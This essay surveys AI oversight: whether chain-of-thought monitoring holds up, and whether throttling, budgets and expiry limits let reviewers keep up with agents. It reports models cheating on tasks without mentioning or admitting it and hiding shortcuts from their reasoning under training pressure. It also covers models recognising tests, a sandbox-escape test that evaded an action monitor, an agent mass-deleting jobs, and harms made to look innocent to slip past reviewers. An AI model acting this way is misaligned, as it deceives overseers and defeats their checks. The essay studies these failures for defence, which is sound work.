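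Colognese's main doubt was that agents like AutoGPT probably wouldn't stay competitive unless developers trained the whole system for results, and that this training might encourage it to obscure its thinking. The assumption about single calls has held up less well than this doubt. A model can now write tens of thousands of words of reasoning before it takes an action, so a lot of planning can happen inside one call. To see that planning, an overseer has to read the written reasoning as well as the messages between calls.

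### Why long reasoning passes through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best modern argument for reading the text a model writes as it reasons. The argument depends on how the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, works. A transformer produces each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result that emerges at the top can return to the bottom only as a token that the model writes and then reads. The number of layers therefore limits how many reasoning steps, each depending on the one before, a model can take without writing. For anything longer, the text serves as working memory, much as paper does for someone doing long multiplication.

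The most serious harms, such as an AI secretly copying its weights out of a company's computers, would probably take elaborate planning. If the planning is long enough, some of it has to appear in the text the model writes, whatever its intentions. This improves on the arguments of 2023, which held only if the model had no bad intentions or was at least forgetful.

The limit on silent reasoning doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text a model writes. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's safety team gives a separate reason to expect readable text: models learn from human writing before any other training, so they tend to reason in human language. Later training can change this habit. The limit on silent reasoning comes from the model's design and lasts as long as the design does, but a model could still commit harmful acts that take little thought without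 writing out its reasoning.

So far the habit has mostly held. Guan, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading the chain of thought had proven effective for detecting misbehaviour in current models. They warned that new training methods or greater scale might end this, and proposed tests to track it. In their paper's subtitle, Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity to monitor models fragile.

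### A model with aims of its own

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini anticipated the objection that a readable scaffold might contain an untrustworthy model. They imagined asking a future GPT-10 with its own goals to organise a Valentine's Day party, and the model writing a plan that secretly serves those goals instead. Their main reply was that such a model wouldn't know enough to do this. Its prompts don't mention that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. Its weights don't change during use, so it could pursue a long scheme only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

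One reader of the essay thought a capable model would easily guess that it was running in a loop, because a prompt containing its own earlier ideas, with notes on why each had failed, could hardly come from anything else. The reader added that a secret plan could persist without being stored in memory if each new call worked it out again from the same situation.

The reader was right about the first point. Scaffolds now list the model's tools in its prompt, and developers train models to use them. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The idea that a model could work out a plan afresh on each call is still speculative. This would also be hard for any plan that needs long reasoning, because the model would have to write out the reasoning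 every time.

The essay made two other suggestions for handling a model that might not be trustworthy. Developers could keep the model at GPT-4's level and improve only its memory, speed and tools, though no leading company has done this. Or they could have a weaker model, such as GPT-4, grade every plan for danger and block any it judges too dangerous. Companies now commonly use one model to monitor another in roughly this way, and the better monitors read whole trajectories.

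### Text that doesn't drive the action

Readable reasoning helps an overseer only if the agent acts on it, and an experiment published in 2023 had already given reason to doubt that it does. When researchers put hints about the answer into prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, the models sometimes argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't strongly persuaded, arguing that a scaffold wouldn't give its model biased prompts and that they had failed to reproduce the effect with GPT-4. Neither reply is very strong. Even if the scaffold is neutral, an agent regularly reads web pages and emails written by people who want something from it. And a failure to reproduce the effect in one model is weak evidence about later ones.

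In a more direct test in 2026, AISI found that every model it tested for cheating on tasks tried to cheat, according to CyberScoop. The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought, and did not reliably admit it when asked. An overseer who read only the reasoning, or only the final report, would have missed many of these cases. This doesn't contradict the argument from working memory, since cheating on a task may take very little thought. But it does mean that written reasoning helps least with small offences, which are also the common ones.

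### When training pushes reasoning out of the text

In October 2026, Google described how training had made a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that the company had mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts, also called reward hacks, are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

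Both can be true because they measure different things. The 61% is a fall in how much the model wrote about shortcuts. The other figures are the proportion of the shortcuts it took that it left out of its reasoning. Neither measures whether shortcuts became more or less common. Google checked that by looking at features of the solutions that typically go with shortcuts, and these rose by 26%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that the number rose by the same 26%, to 126. The shortcuts it never mentioned would rise from 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. The number of words about shortcuts could still drop by 61% if the model wrote much less about each one. Someone who tracked only the word count would wrongly conclude that cheating had fallen by more than half.

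A model can avoid a penalty on what it writes by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Because the shortcut still earns a good score on the task, training favours not mentioning it. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. Researchers had deliberately produced a similar result in an earlier experiment. A little training pressure on the reasoning made agents more capable and better aligned, but too much made them hide their intent and keep cheating.

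Google's figures come from one small run that wasn't part of any production model, so they don't show how often Gemini 4 Argon takes silent shortcuts. Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning would still have been worthwhile. But someone who read only the reasoning couldn't have known that the rest were missing. Google found them because it also examined the solutions.

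Google concludes that developers shouldn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That removes one cause of the problem but probably won't be enough. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models got better at reasoning silently as they got better at predicting text, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over the reasoning. These abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, because a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more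 intelligent.

Products already show signs of this. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI said it hadn't intended this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects monitoring to keep getting harder. His essay *An Alien Mind*, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes the company's ability to rely on such monitoring as "progressively diminishing".

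### What 25 experts expect to erode

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) is the widest survey of these worries. The researchers interviewed 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They looked at five sources of evidence about what an AI system is doing.

| Source of evidence | How it could degrade | What could preserve or strengthen it |
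|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, in tests and in use | Models recognise tests and act differently in them; their work becomes too hard for people to judge | More realistic tests; safeguards that block or reverse suspicious actions |
| Written reasoning | Training distorts the text; new designs reason in internal states instead | Keeping the reasoning out of training targets; keeping designs that reason in text |
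| Activations and circuits, the calculations inside the network | Training moves the model's concepts away from ones that people recognise | Measuring that drift; better tools for reading the calculations |
| Memory | Agents store memories as numbers, or keep changing their weights between sessions | Memories in text; logs detailed enough to reproduce an incident |
| Honesty training, which aims to make models report on themselves | Honesty learned in training may not carry over to real use | Research on training that carries over; other evidence, kept out of training, to check the reports against |

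Taylor and colleagues found more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade. They concluded that the foundations of oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes, and that newer methods aren't mature enough to replace current ones. Their finding about memory bears most directly on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whose whole argument assumes that people can read the agent's beliefs. People couldn't do that if the agent stored its memories as numbers, and developers don't have to keep memories in text if another format works better.

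In its summary of the study, AISI says that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, called present oversight "Not great, not terrible" and thought that people can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things. The experts disagreed about much of the future, including whether designs that reason internally will replace those that reason in text, and whether watching and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm without evidence that the model is aligned.

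Interviews are a good way to collect possible failures before they happen, particularly from people who see unpublished work at several companies. They also show where informed people disagree. They can't establish how often a model hides its reasoning or how soon a given source of evidence will fail. The 25 experts have read much of the same research, so their answers are not 25 independent observations, and some work for the companies whose systems are in question. The study's probabilities are also judgements, with "likely" meaning a 55–75% chance that a problem becomes as severe as stated before AI fully automates AI research. The recommendations are the researchers' own, and not every expert endorsed them.

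In December, AISI reported pre-release tests of new models in Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). It found that many of the properties that oversight relies on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this without being told.

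Another test gives some idea of what overseers would lose if they couldn't see the reasoning. Researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a sealed-off environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

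## Proposals to slow an agent down

An overseer who reads an agent's reasoning or checks its actions can work only as fast as they can read. An agent acting without human involvement may take several consequential actions in quick succession, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) warned, and have large effects before a person notices. One response is throttling, which limits how fast, how much or how long an agent may think or act.

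### Four kinds of slowing

People use "slowing" for four different changes, and each gives an overseer something different.

| What the limit applies to | In the case of the room in Leeds | What an overseer gains | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | The model takes an hour to choose each step | Time to read one step before the next | Which actions the agent can take |
| Actions per hour | The agent may submit one booking form an hour | A ceiling on how fast damage builds up | The harm that one action can do |
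| Certain actions | The agent waits for permission before it pays a deposit | A decision before the effect | The speed of everything else |
| Total steps or lifetime | The agent stops after 50 steps until the organiser restarts it | Assurance that a forgotten agent stops | The agent's speed until then |

Slowing an agent in one way doesn't automatically slow it in others. An agent that thinks for an hour can then delete a thousand files with a single command. If an agent is limited to ten actions an hour, it can still think at full speed between them, so it may use the wait to plan.

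Approval prompts already pause an agent before certain actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a version in which the software that coordinates the agents can also call for an unplanned review when costs rise or behaviour looks unusual. Pausing to ask a short question about what the user wants may also save an agent hours of work on the wrong task.

All four limits apply to agents that already exist, whereas slowing AI development delays the building of more capable models. A government could halt the training of new models without slowing any agent in use, and a company could throttle every agent it sells while training its next model as fast as possible.

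### Agents that expire

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, suggested a limit on agents' lifetimes in a 2024 podcast, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). He was worried about agents that keep running after their owners have lost interest. Somebody could pay for ten years of computing in advance and walk away. In one of his examples, a person with a grudge spends $500 on an agent that harasses someone wherever their name appears online, and the harassment would continue even if the person who paid for it forgot the quarrel.

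Zittrain proposed that an agent should stop after a certain number of steps and "chill out until it is reanimated through human intervention". The idea comes from internet routing. Routers pass data along in packets, and a badly configured network could send a packet round in circles forever, so each packet carries a "time to live", the number of hops after which a router discards it. Some kinds of agent could be allowed more steps than others. If websites could see how many steps an agent had left, they could be wary of one with a million.

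The time-to-live limit on internet packets works because routers enforce it, whatever the sender wants. An expiry rule for agents would also need outside enforcement, because an agent takes its steps inside a scaffold that its owner controls. The company that runs the model could most plausibly count the steps, but that again leaves out downloadable models. An agent that can start other agents would also have to share its remaining steps with them, or it could avoid the limit by starting new ones.

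Expiry is a good way to stop abandoned agents, which run without oversight. It does much less to prevent fast mistakes, since an agent can do serious damage well within its first 50 steps.

### When reviewers can keep up

While an agent is running, whether people can check its work depends on a simple inequality, which Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses to analyse human review of AI output. Let V be the number of items that need review in a given period, L the reviewer time that each one needs, and C the reviewer time available in that period. Reviewers can check everything properly only if

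V × L ≤ C.

Suppose an agent submits 60 actions an hour, each takes two minutes to check, and one reviewer has 40 minutes an hour for checking. Checking every action would take 120 minutes, so the reviewer can either check a third of them properly or spend 40 seconds on each. If a throttle limits the agent to 20 actions an hour, checking them all takes 40 minutes, exactly the time the reviewer has.

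Suppose a job takes 600 actions, 2% of them are harmful, and a proper check catches 90% of harmful actions. At full speed, the job takes ten hours. The reviewer has time to properly check only 200 actions and catches three or four of the 12 harmful ones, so about eight get through. With the throttle, the job takes 30 hours, the reviewer can check every action, and about one harmful action gets through.

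The throttle doesn't reduce the work of checking. The reviewer now spends 20 hours on the job instead of under seven, and the company could have had the same protection in ten hours by hiring two more reviewers. It could also have lowered V by exempting harmless actions from review, or lowered L with tools that make an action quicker to understand. Throttling is a way to stay within the limit when reviewers are scarce and the job can wait.

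Another reason Naito prefers caps on volume to hiring is growth in the review load. If the load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling capacity once delays overload by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective. Halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left before overload, and a binding cap on volume leaves only growth in the time each item takes to review.

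Naito wrote about patent offices, courts and peer review, where anyone may submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce. One large preprint server responded in 2026 by limiting each person to two submissions a month. Some evidence suggests that reviewers do worse when they have less time. Patent examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. But Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and nobody has measured L or C for the oversight of agents.

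Agents are an easier case than patents in one respect, because a company that runs its own agents can lower V by changing a setting, while a patent office can't control how many people apply. But agents are also harder, because C may fall as V rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a finite pool, so reviewing harmless requests leaves less attention for a dangerous one.

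### Budgets for actions

*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) recommends budgets that distinguish between actions such as a web search and a bank transfer, which a plain cap on actions per hour would count the same. Malhotra, who works at Anthropic on the systems that test and merge the company's code, describes an accident there. An agent was removing computing jobs it judged no longer useful when part of its command came out empty. This removed the filter, so the command matched every job. About 200 jobs disappeared in 90 seconds, and roughly 20 engineers lost work. Some of the jobs were long training runs that may not have had saved copies.

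No reviewer could have kept up with this, since checking 200 deletions would have taken over half an hour even at ten seconds each. Taking away the agent's permission to delete would have prevented the accident, but a person would then have to carry out every legitimate deletion. Malhotra's budgets instead depend on how much the agent does, how fast it acts, whether it can undo the action and who will notice a mistake.

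A cap that refills over time can limit both how much an agent does and how fast it does it. After the accident, a neighbouring team limited deletions to a fixed number per hour for each kind of resource in each part of the system. A person can override the limit, but not from inside an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that such a cap would have stopped the runaway command after a few tens of deletions. Some of those deletions could still have been irreversible, so whether an action can be undone matters separately. For example, an agent may switch a new feature on for Anthropic's own staff and switch it off if they report bugs, but it needs a second approval to release the feature to customers.

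The remaining consideration, who will notice a mistake, leads to less obvious rules. An agent may turn a disabled software test back on, because if that was a mistake the test will visibly fail, but it is not allowed to disable a test, because a bug could then reach customers without any indicator showing a problem. Malhotra's team also sets alarms on totals. One alarm went off because an agent had opened far more investigations than usual. Each looked reasonable, but dozens concerned the same underlying fault. A similar alarm could have caught the agent in Leeds on its third or fourth refundable deposit.

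Malhotra reports that a written instruction to an agent works about 80% of the time, so separate software enforces the hard limits by counting requests and refusing any over the cap. That software also assigns each agent an identity, which any job the agent starts inherits. Because the agent and those jobs all draw on the same budget, this solves the problem that an expiry rule has with agents that start other agents, at least within one company. The talk is good evidence that a busy company can work with such limits. However, it is one engineer's account and gives no figures for accidents before and after the caps, so it is weak evidence of how much harm they prevent.

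### Limits that follow the reviewers

Malhotra's caps depend on the damage an action could do. A cap can also depend on how much the reviewers can handle, which builds Naito's inequality into the system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), guidance for the Australian government, recommends this. An organisation decides how much review each person can sustain at each level of risk. If the load exceeds that amount, the system must add delay, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, which keeps those actions out of the review queue.

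It is hard to tell when reviewers have reached their limit. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long people look at each one, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they catch. The planted errors are probably the most informative, because a short queue and a high approval rate could equally mean that the agent is behaving well or that people have stopped reading. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent or reverse what it has done. The guidance offers reasoned recommendations but doesn't report a trial in which an organisation slowed its agents this way and compared the results.

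### Decisions that cannot wait

Delay can also do harm. If an intruder is copying files out of a company's network, a defensive agent that waits 15 minutes for approval may act after the files have gone. Ghanem, a security researcher, compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When the available time is shorter, a person can't approve each action, so the company must either let the agent act without approval or prevent it from taking that action at all.

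*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes that people decide in advance what an agent may do at full speed. An accountable person sets an "action envelope" that lists the permitted actions and their bounds. Each action must be reversible soon enough for the organisation to tolerate a mistake. For example, the agent may block a suspicious address if the block expires automatically. It may disconnect an important machine without approval only if staff have tested how to restore it. A person must always decide whether to retrain the system that detects attacks, because an attacker may have tampered with the data.

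People check a sample of the agent's actions afterwards and can halt it at any time. Ghanem argues that this catches more mistakes than asking someone to approve a flood of requests, though the article presents its main claims as hypotheses to test. Reversibility can also be hard to judge. A shop can lift a mistaken block on its payment system after ten minutes, but it can't recover the sales it lost in that time. Someone has to consider such consequences when drawing up the envelope, because nobody will have time later.

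### A superintelligence on slow hardware

The limits so far apply to an agent's actions. Lester Leong proposed in 2024 to slow the thinking itself, and for a much more powerful system: a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. Leong started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that an AI could surpass people by thinking better, by thinking faster or by working in large numbers. Leong turned this into a formula:

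total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents.

If the formula holds, developers could slow an AI's thinking until people could follow and check it, without reducing its quality. Leong imagined a plant whose slow biology took 30 or 40 years, instead of about ten, to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity. The theory would be just as valuable, and people would have had decades to anticipate it.

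Leong didn't think that slowing down an ordinary computer would be enough. Even calculators from the 1960s do arithmetic faster than people, and an AI that escaped its restrictions could use the computer's full speed. Leong therefore proposed running the AI on a physical medium that nobody could speed up beyond a certain point. A weakness of this proposal is that developers might have to train the AI on fast hardware first, so it would be both capable and fast before they moved it. A reader also doubted that an approach requiring AI developers to start again on new hardware could have much influence when progress was already so quick.

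The formula rests on intuition rather than measurement. Multiplying speed by quality implies that a weaker overseer could always match a slow genius by being fast enough. Leong recognised the standard counterexample, that a chimpanzee given a million years wouldn't discover relativity. Leong answered that people and advanced AIs are general thinkers in a way that chimpanzees are not, so extra time may help people catch up, but nobody knows whether that is right.

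### The StarCraft II test

Leong tested part of the idea with StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight. Researchers had made a version that language models can play through text. The program summarises the state of the game, and the model writes an assessment and a list of actions, which wait in a queue. Leong used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took an average of 6.153 seconds to respond.

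The researchers had made the game wait for the model, which won 11 of 20 games against the built-in opponent at Level 5. When Leong let the game run in real time, the model won no games against that opponent, even without added delays. Leong therefore switched to the easiest opponent and added delays to each response.

| Delay added (seconds) | Average response time (seconds) | Games won out of 10 |
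|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 6.2 | 12.3 | 10 |
| 12.3 | 18.5 | 9 |
| 18.5 | 24.6 | 7 |
| 24.6 | 30.8 | 2 |
| 30.8 | 36.9 | 0 |

With its response time tripled, the model lost only one game, probably because the queue kept its units busy while it was thinking. At six times the normal response time, it lost every game to a very weak opponent. Ten games per setting are too few to show exactly where the decline begins, but a drop from ten wins to none is too large to be luck.

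Leong's conclusion that the model still made the right decisions and lost only because it was slow is hard to accept given the published log of a losing game. Nearly 14 minutes in, the model had more than 12,000 units of the game's main resource unspent and an "army" consisting only of workers, and it described this as the early game. Delay may explain some of this, but a good player who knew that orders would arrive late would have spent the resources on defences.

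A commenter made a more general version of this criticism. A fast player wins by controlling individual units closely, while a slow one should build defences that work without orders and concentrate on the economy and long-term strategy. GPT-3.5 had never learned to play slowly, so its results show only how badly an unprepared agent copes with delay, and a safety argument based on them would underestimate what slowed agents could do. The commenter recommended training agents from scratch at many different speeds, in a game simple enough to make that affordable.

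Leong replied that a model with stronger reasoning might work out for itself that it was too slow and change its strategy. That may well be true, but it would make throttling less useful, because throttling would hinder the most capable agents least.

### Newer tests against the clock

GPT-3.5 is a very old model and was never trained to work as an agent. For some time there was little better evidence, because most tests pause the environment while the agent thinks, as *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) pointed out. Several recent studies have tested newer models in environments that keep changing while the agent thinks.

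Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, built 180 tasks from six types of game, including Snake, Tetris and Mario. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a small decision model that took about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 on a scale of 0 to 100, against Jev's 13.51. Even a delay of less than a second can lose a game. In one game of Snake, a left turn was safe when the model saw the board, but the snake moved during the 824 milliseconds the model took to respond, and the turn killed it.

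Other studies, using much better models than GPT-3.5, support Leong's basic claim that enough delay can cancel an advantage in reasoning. In real-time contests, *Beyond Scaling* (2026) rated a version of the Qwen3 model that answers directly nearly 200 points above the version that reasons at length first. In the multiplayer shooting games of *ROAR* (2026), every model did worse on average in real time than when taking turns. But two weaker models held their scores or slightly improved them in competitive games, where delay reduced their stronger opponents' lead.

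The commenter's criticism also holds up. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, try out corrections while the game was paused and write instructions suited to live play. These instructions raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19, although its weights and the game's speed stayed the same. An agent's first score under time pressure can therefore be far below what it could achieve. However, the experiment improved a fast model, not a slow one. Nobody has yet published a study that tests the criticism directly by training a capable agent to work under a throttle and measuring how much of its ability it recovers.

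The same result shows that slowing one agent's thinking gives limited protection if that agent can write instructions for another. GPT-6.1-sol was too slow to play, but a faster model used its conclusions successfully. A limit on thinking has to cover everything the agent can direct, as Malhotra's shared budgets do.

Games also exaggerate how much slowness hurts an agent, because opponents and obstacles keep moving while it thinks. Most of an agent's ordinary work is less urgent. The rooms in Leeds would probably still be free a minute later, and a program that takes all night to write is no worse for it. Slower thinking would weaken an agent that has to act faster than an opponent, such as one attacking a network with active defenders, but it would have little effect on an agent whose task can wait.

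### A fast overseer for a slow superintelligence

In 2026 Leong restated the proposal in a stronger form. The superintelligence would take perhaps one action a month. A weaker AI, about as capable as today's best models but running far faster, would examine each action before it reached the outside world and veto any that moved towards a catastrophe. Leong argued that the number of physical routes to a catastrophe is finite, so an overseer with enough time could list and guard them all, no matter how clever the AI it was watching.

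This version improves on the earlier one by separating the overseer's time to think from its ability to respond. Its time to think depends on how much faster it is than the superintelligence, but its ability to respond depends on real time, because installing a software fix takes minutes and coordinating institutions takes weeks. Even an overseer that thinks a trillion times faster is no use if the superintelligence acts every nanosecond and the defence takes a day to put in place.

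Listing the routes is much less convincing. Leong's example is a 50-page mathematical proof that the AI releases over about a month. If the proof comes out one bit at a time, looking 60 bits ahead means checking 2^60 possible continuations, or about 10^18, which Leong considers feasible. If it comes out in tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the overseer can look only about four tokens ahead. Leong took this as a reason to release the output bit by bit, but smaller pieces don't let the overseer see any further, because a choice among 50,000 tokens carries nearly 16 bits and four tokens are therefore almost the same distance as 60 bits. In ordinary text, 60 bits is less than eight characters, a tiny part of a 50-page proof.

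Leong answered a similar objection by pointing out that the overseer can also see everything released so far. If a message has already authorised a military plan and begun to name the weapons, few endings are possible, and the overseer can step in before the last word. This works when the danger is plain from the text. The reader who raised the objection had a harder case in mind, in which a long technical output contains something the overseer doesn't understand and a final, trivial step triggers it. Extra time helps only if the overseer could eventually understand the output.

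Leong also argued that companies would accept the delay, because one verified breakthrough a month would still create more value than the world could quickly absorb. Another reader disagreed and expected most companies to believe they could find methods that were both safe and faster. Even with the delay, Leong claimed only that the overseer could block catastrophes it can recognise, and left subtler conflicts between the AI's aims and people's to other methods.

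## Why slowing an agent does not make it aligned

In Leong's scheme, the overseer provides the protection and the slow pace only gives it time. Throttling any agent changes when it acts, or how much it does in an hour, but not what it is trying to do, so it doesn't make the agent better aligned. An agent that has misread its goal, or that prioritises finishing over respecting a limit, will choose the same actions at a tenth of the speed. The delay prevents harm only if somebody examines a harmful action before it takes effect, recognises the harm and can stop it. Extra time makes the action easier to examine, but it doesn't give a reviewer the knowledge to recognise harm or the authority to stop it.

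A limit on total steps is a partial exception, because it cancels actions instead of postponing them. If the agent in Leeds stops for good after 50 steps, it can't do any harm at step 51, even if nobody is watching. But the limit prevents harm only by stopping the agent's useful work too, and switching the agent off would protect the organisation more completely.

A throttle might even make an agent behave slightly worse, because an agent with a tight deadline has some reason to look for a way around it, as it might with a spending limit. This is speculative, and it should matter little when the agent has plenty of time.

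### Limiting abilities and shaping motives

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. John Danaher summarised Bostrom's methods of capability control for IEET, a technology think tank. *Motivation selection method*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, lists the methods of shaping goals. The last column of this table adds a rough equivalent for today's agents.

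| Method | Limits or shapes | What people do | Rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Abilities | Confine the AI | Running it on a sealed-off computer |
| Incentives | Abilities | Arrange its surroundings so that cooperating pays | Giving it more access only while its record stays clean |
| Stunting | Abilities | Restrict its faculties or information | Slowing its thinking |
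| Tripwires | Abilities | Watch for danger signs and shut it down | A monitor that pauses it |
| Direct specification | Motives | State its goals or rules | Written rules on what it may pay for |
| Domesticity | Motives | Give it modest aims | A task no bigger than booking one room |
| Indirect normativity | Motives | Describe a way for it to work out what to value | Telling it to do what the organiser would want after thinking it over |
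| Augmentation | Motives | Start with a system that has acceptable motives and make it more capable | Adding tools to a model that people already trust |

Slowing an agent's thinking is a form of what Bostrom called stunting, a type of capability control that includes running an AI on slow hardware. Bostrom considered such controls temporary and auxiliary. According to *Superintelligence 20*, a reading guide to his book, people will at some point want to select the motivations of AIs. Danaher's summary reports that Bostrom also held that whether people use capability control or motivation selection, they must have it in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because the AI may be impossible to constrain afterwards.

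Another guide in the series, *Superintelligence 13*, discusses the problem of what to do with a bad AI once it is under control. Boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to delay a superintelligence. People could study the AI or get limited work out of it, but they couldn't safely give it the freedom that would make it most useful.

Bostrom's argument was about superintelligence, and only part of it applies to an agent that books rooms. Limits on a weak agent could be permanent, much as banks limit what clerks can pay out for decades without expecting them to outgrow the limits. Such limits are still auxiliary, though, because tightening them won't make a dishonest clerk honest or a misaligned agent aligned.

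Leong accepts much of this. In 2024 Leong rejected the idea that people could control a superintelligence merely by running it on slower computers, because this would be another way of boxing it, and given unlimited time the superintelligence would find a way out. Leong hoped instead that people could align the AI through the supervision a slow pace allows.

To get from supervision to alignment, Leong looked to iterated amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Roughly, people use many copies of an AI they trust to help train a slightly stronger one, then repeat the process with the stronger one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, doubted that alignment would survive across so many agents. Leong suggested giving the weaker supervisor more time instead of more copies. Slowing is then a step towards shaping the agent's motives, so the plan avoids the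 objection in principle. But the plan depends entirely on the supervisor being able to tell good behaviour from bad. Leong's StarCraft games measured how much a slow player loses and didn't test whether a weaker player could have supervised it.

### When the reviewer can read everything

Review depends heavily on recognising harm, as an invented example shows. An agent takes 600 actions an hour, and one in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer can read 120 actions an hour. Some harmful actions are obvious, such as deleting a customer database, and the reviewer catches 90% of the ones they read. Others look innocent, such as changing one line of settings so that a server stops saving backups, which nobody will notice until they need one. The reviewer catches only 10% of the ones they read of this kind.

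Suppose a throttle limits the agent to 120 actions an hour, so the review load V × L no longer exceeds the capacity C and the reviewer can read everything. The table separates the case where every harmful action is obviously harmful from the case where they all look harmless.

| Harmful actions that get through | All plain | All innocent-looking |
|---|---|---|
| Per 10,000 actions, full speed | 8.2 | 9.8 |
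| Per 10,000 actions, throttled | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Per hour, full speed | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Per hour, throttled | 0.012 | 0.11 |

Ten of every 10,000 actions are harmful. At full speed, the reviewer reads a fifth of the actions, so on average they see two of the ten harmful ones. They catch an average of 1.8 if the harms are obvious, but only 0.2 if the actions look innocent. With the throttle, they see all ten and catch nine if the harms are obvious, but only one if the actions look innocent.

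The throttle greatly reduces harms per hour, and even innocent-looking harms fall by more than four fifths. Almost all of that improvement comes from the agent doing a fifth as much work. Completing all 10,000 actions takes 83 hours with the throttle instead of 17, and results in nine innocent-looking harms instead of 9.8.

In general, the number of harms that get through per action is

h × (1 − f × d),

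where h is the share of actions that are harmful, f is the share that the reviewer reads and d is the chance that they recognise a harmful action when they read it. Throttling raises f, which can't go above 1. Better inspection raises d, and better alignment lowers h.

If better inspection raised d from 10% to 50% for innocent-looking actions, nine harms per 10,000 would get through at full speed, the same number as with the throttle alone. Using both would leave five. Halving h instead, with neither the throttle nor better inspection, would leave 4.9.

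These numbers are based on a mix of plain and innocent-looking harms that stays the same whatever the reviewer does. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that makes careless mistakes, but an agent trying to get something past the reviewer would choose actions that look innocent. Its harms would then move from the column where throttling works well to the one where it barely works. The same shift can happen without any planning by the agent if developers train a model on the reviewer's verdicts, because training then favours whatever the reviewer misses, much as Google's misplaced penalty favoured shortcuts that the model didn't mention.

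### Many agents, single actions and faster rivals

A company that finds one throttled agent too slow may run five, which by Leong's formula cancels a fivefold cut in speed. Together the five agents take 600 actions an hour, the reviewer is back to reading a fifth of them, and the plain harms that get through return to 8.2 per 10,000.

Running more agents doesn't fully cancel the effect of slowing each one, because five agents can't finish a job five times sooner if each step depends on the one before. But many tasks divide easily, such as searching for a flaw in a large program or sending messages to thousands of people. A shared budget like Malhotra's solves the problem inside one company, but nobody can impose one on agents that different people run on different machines.

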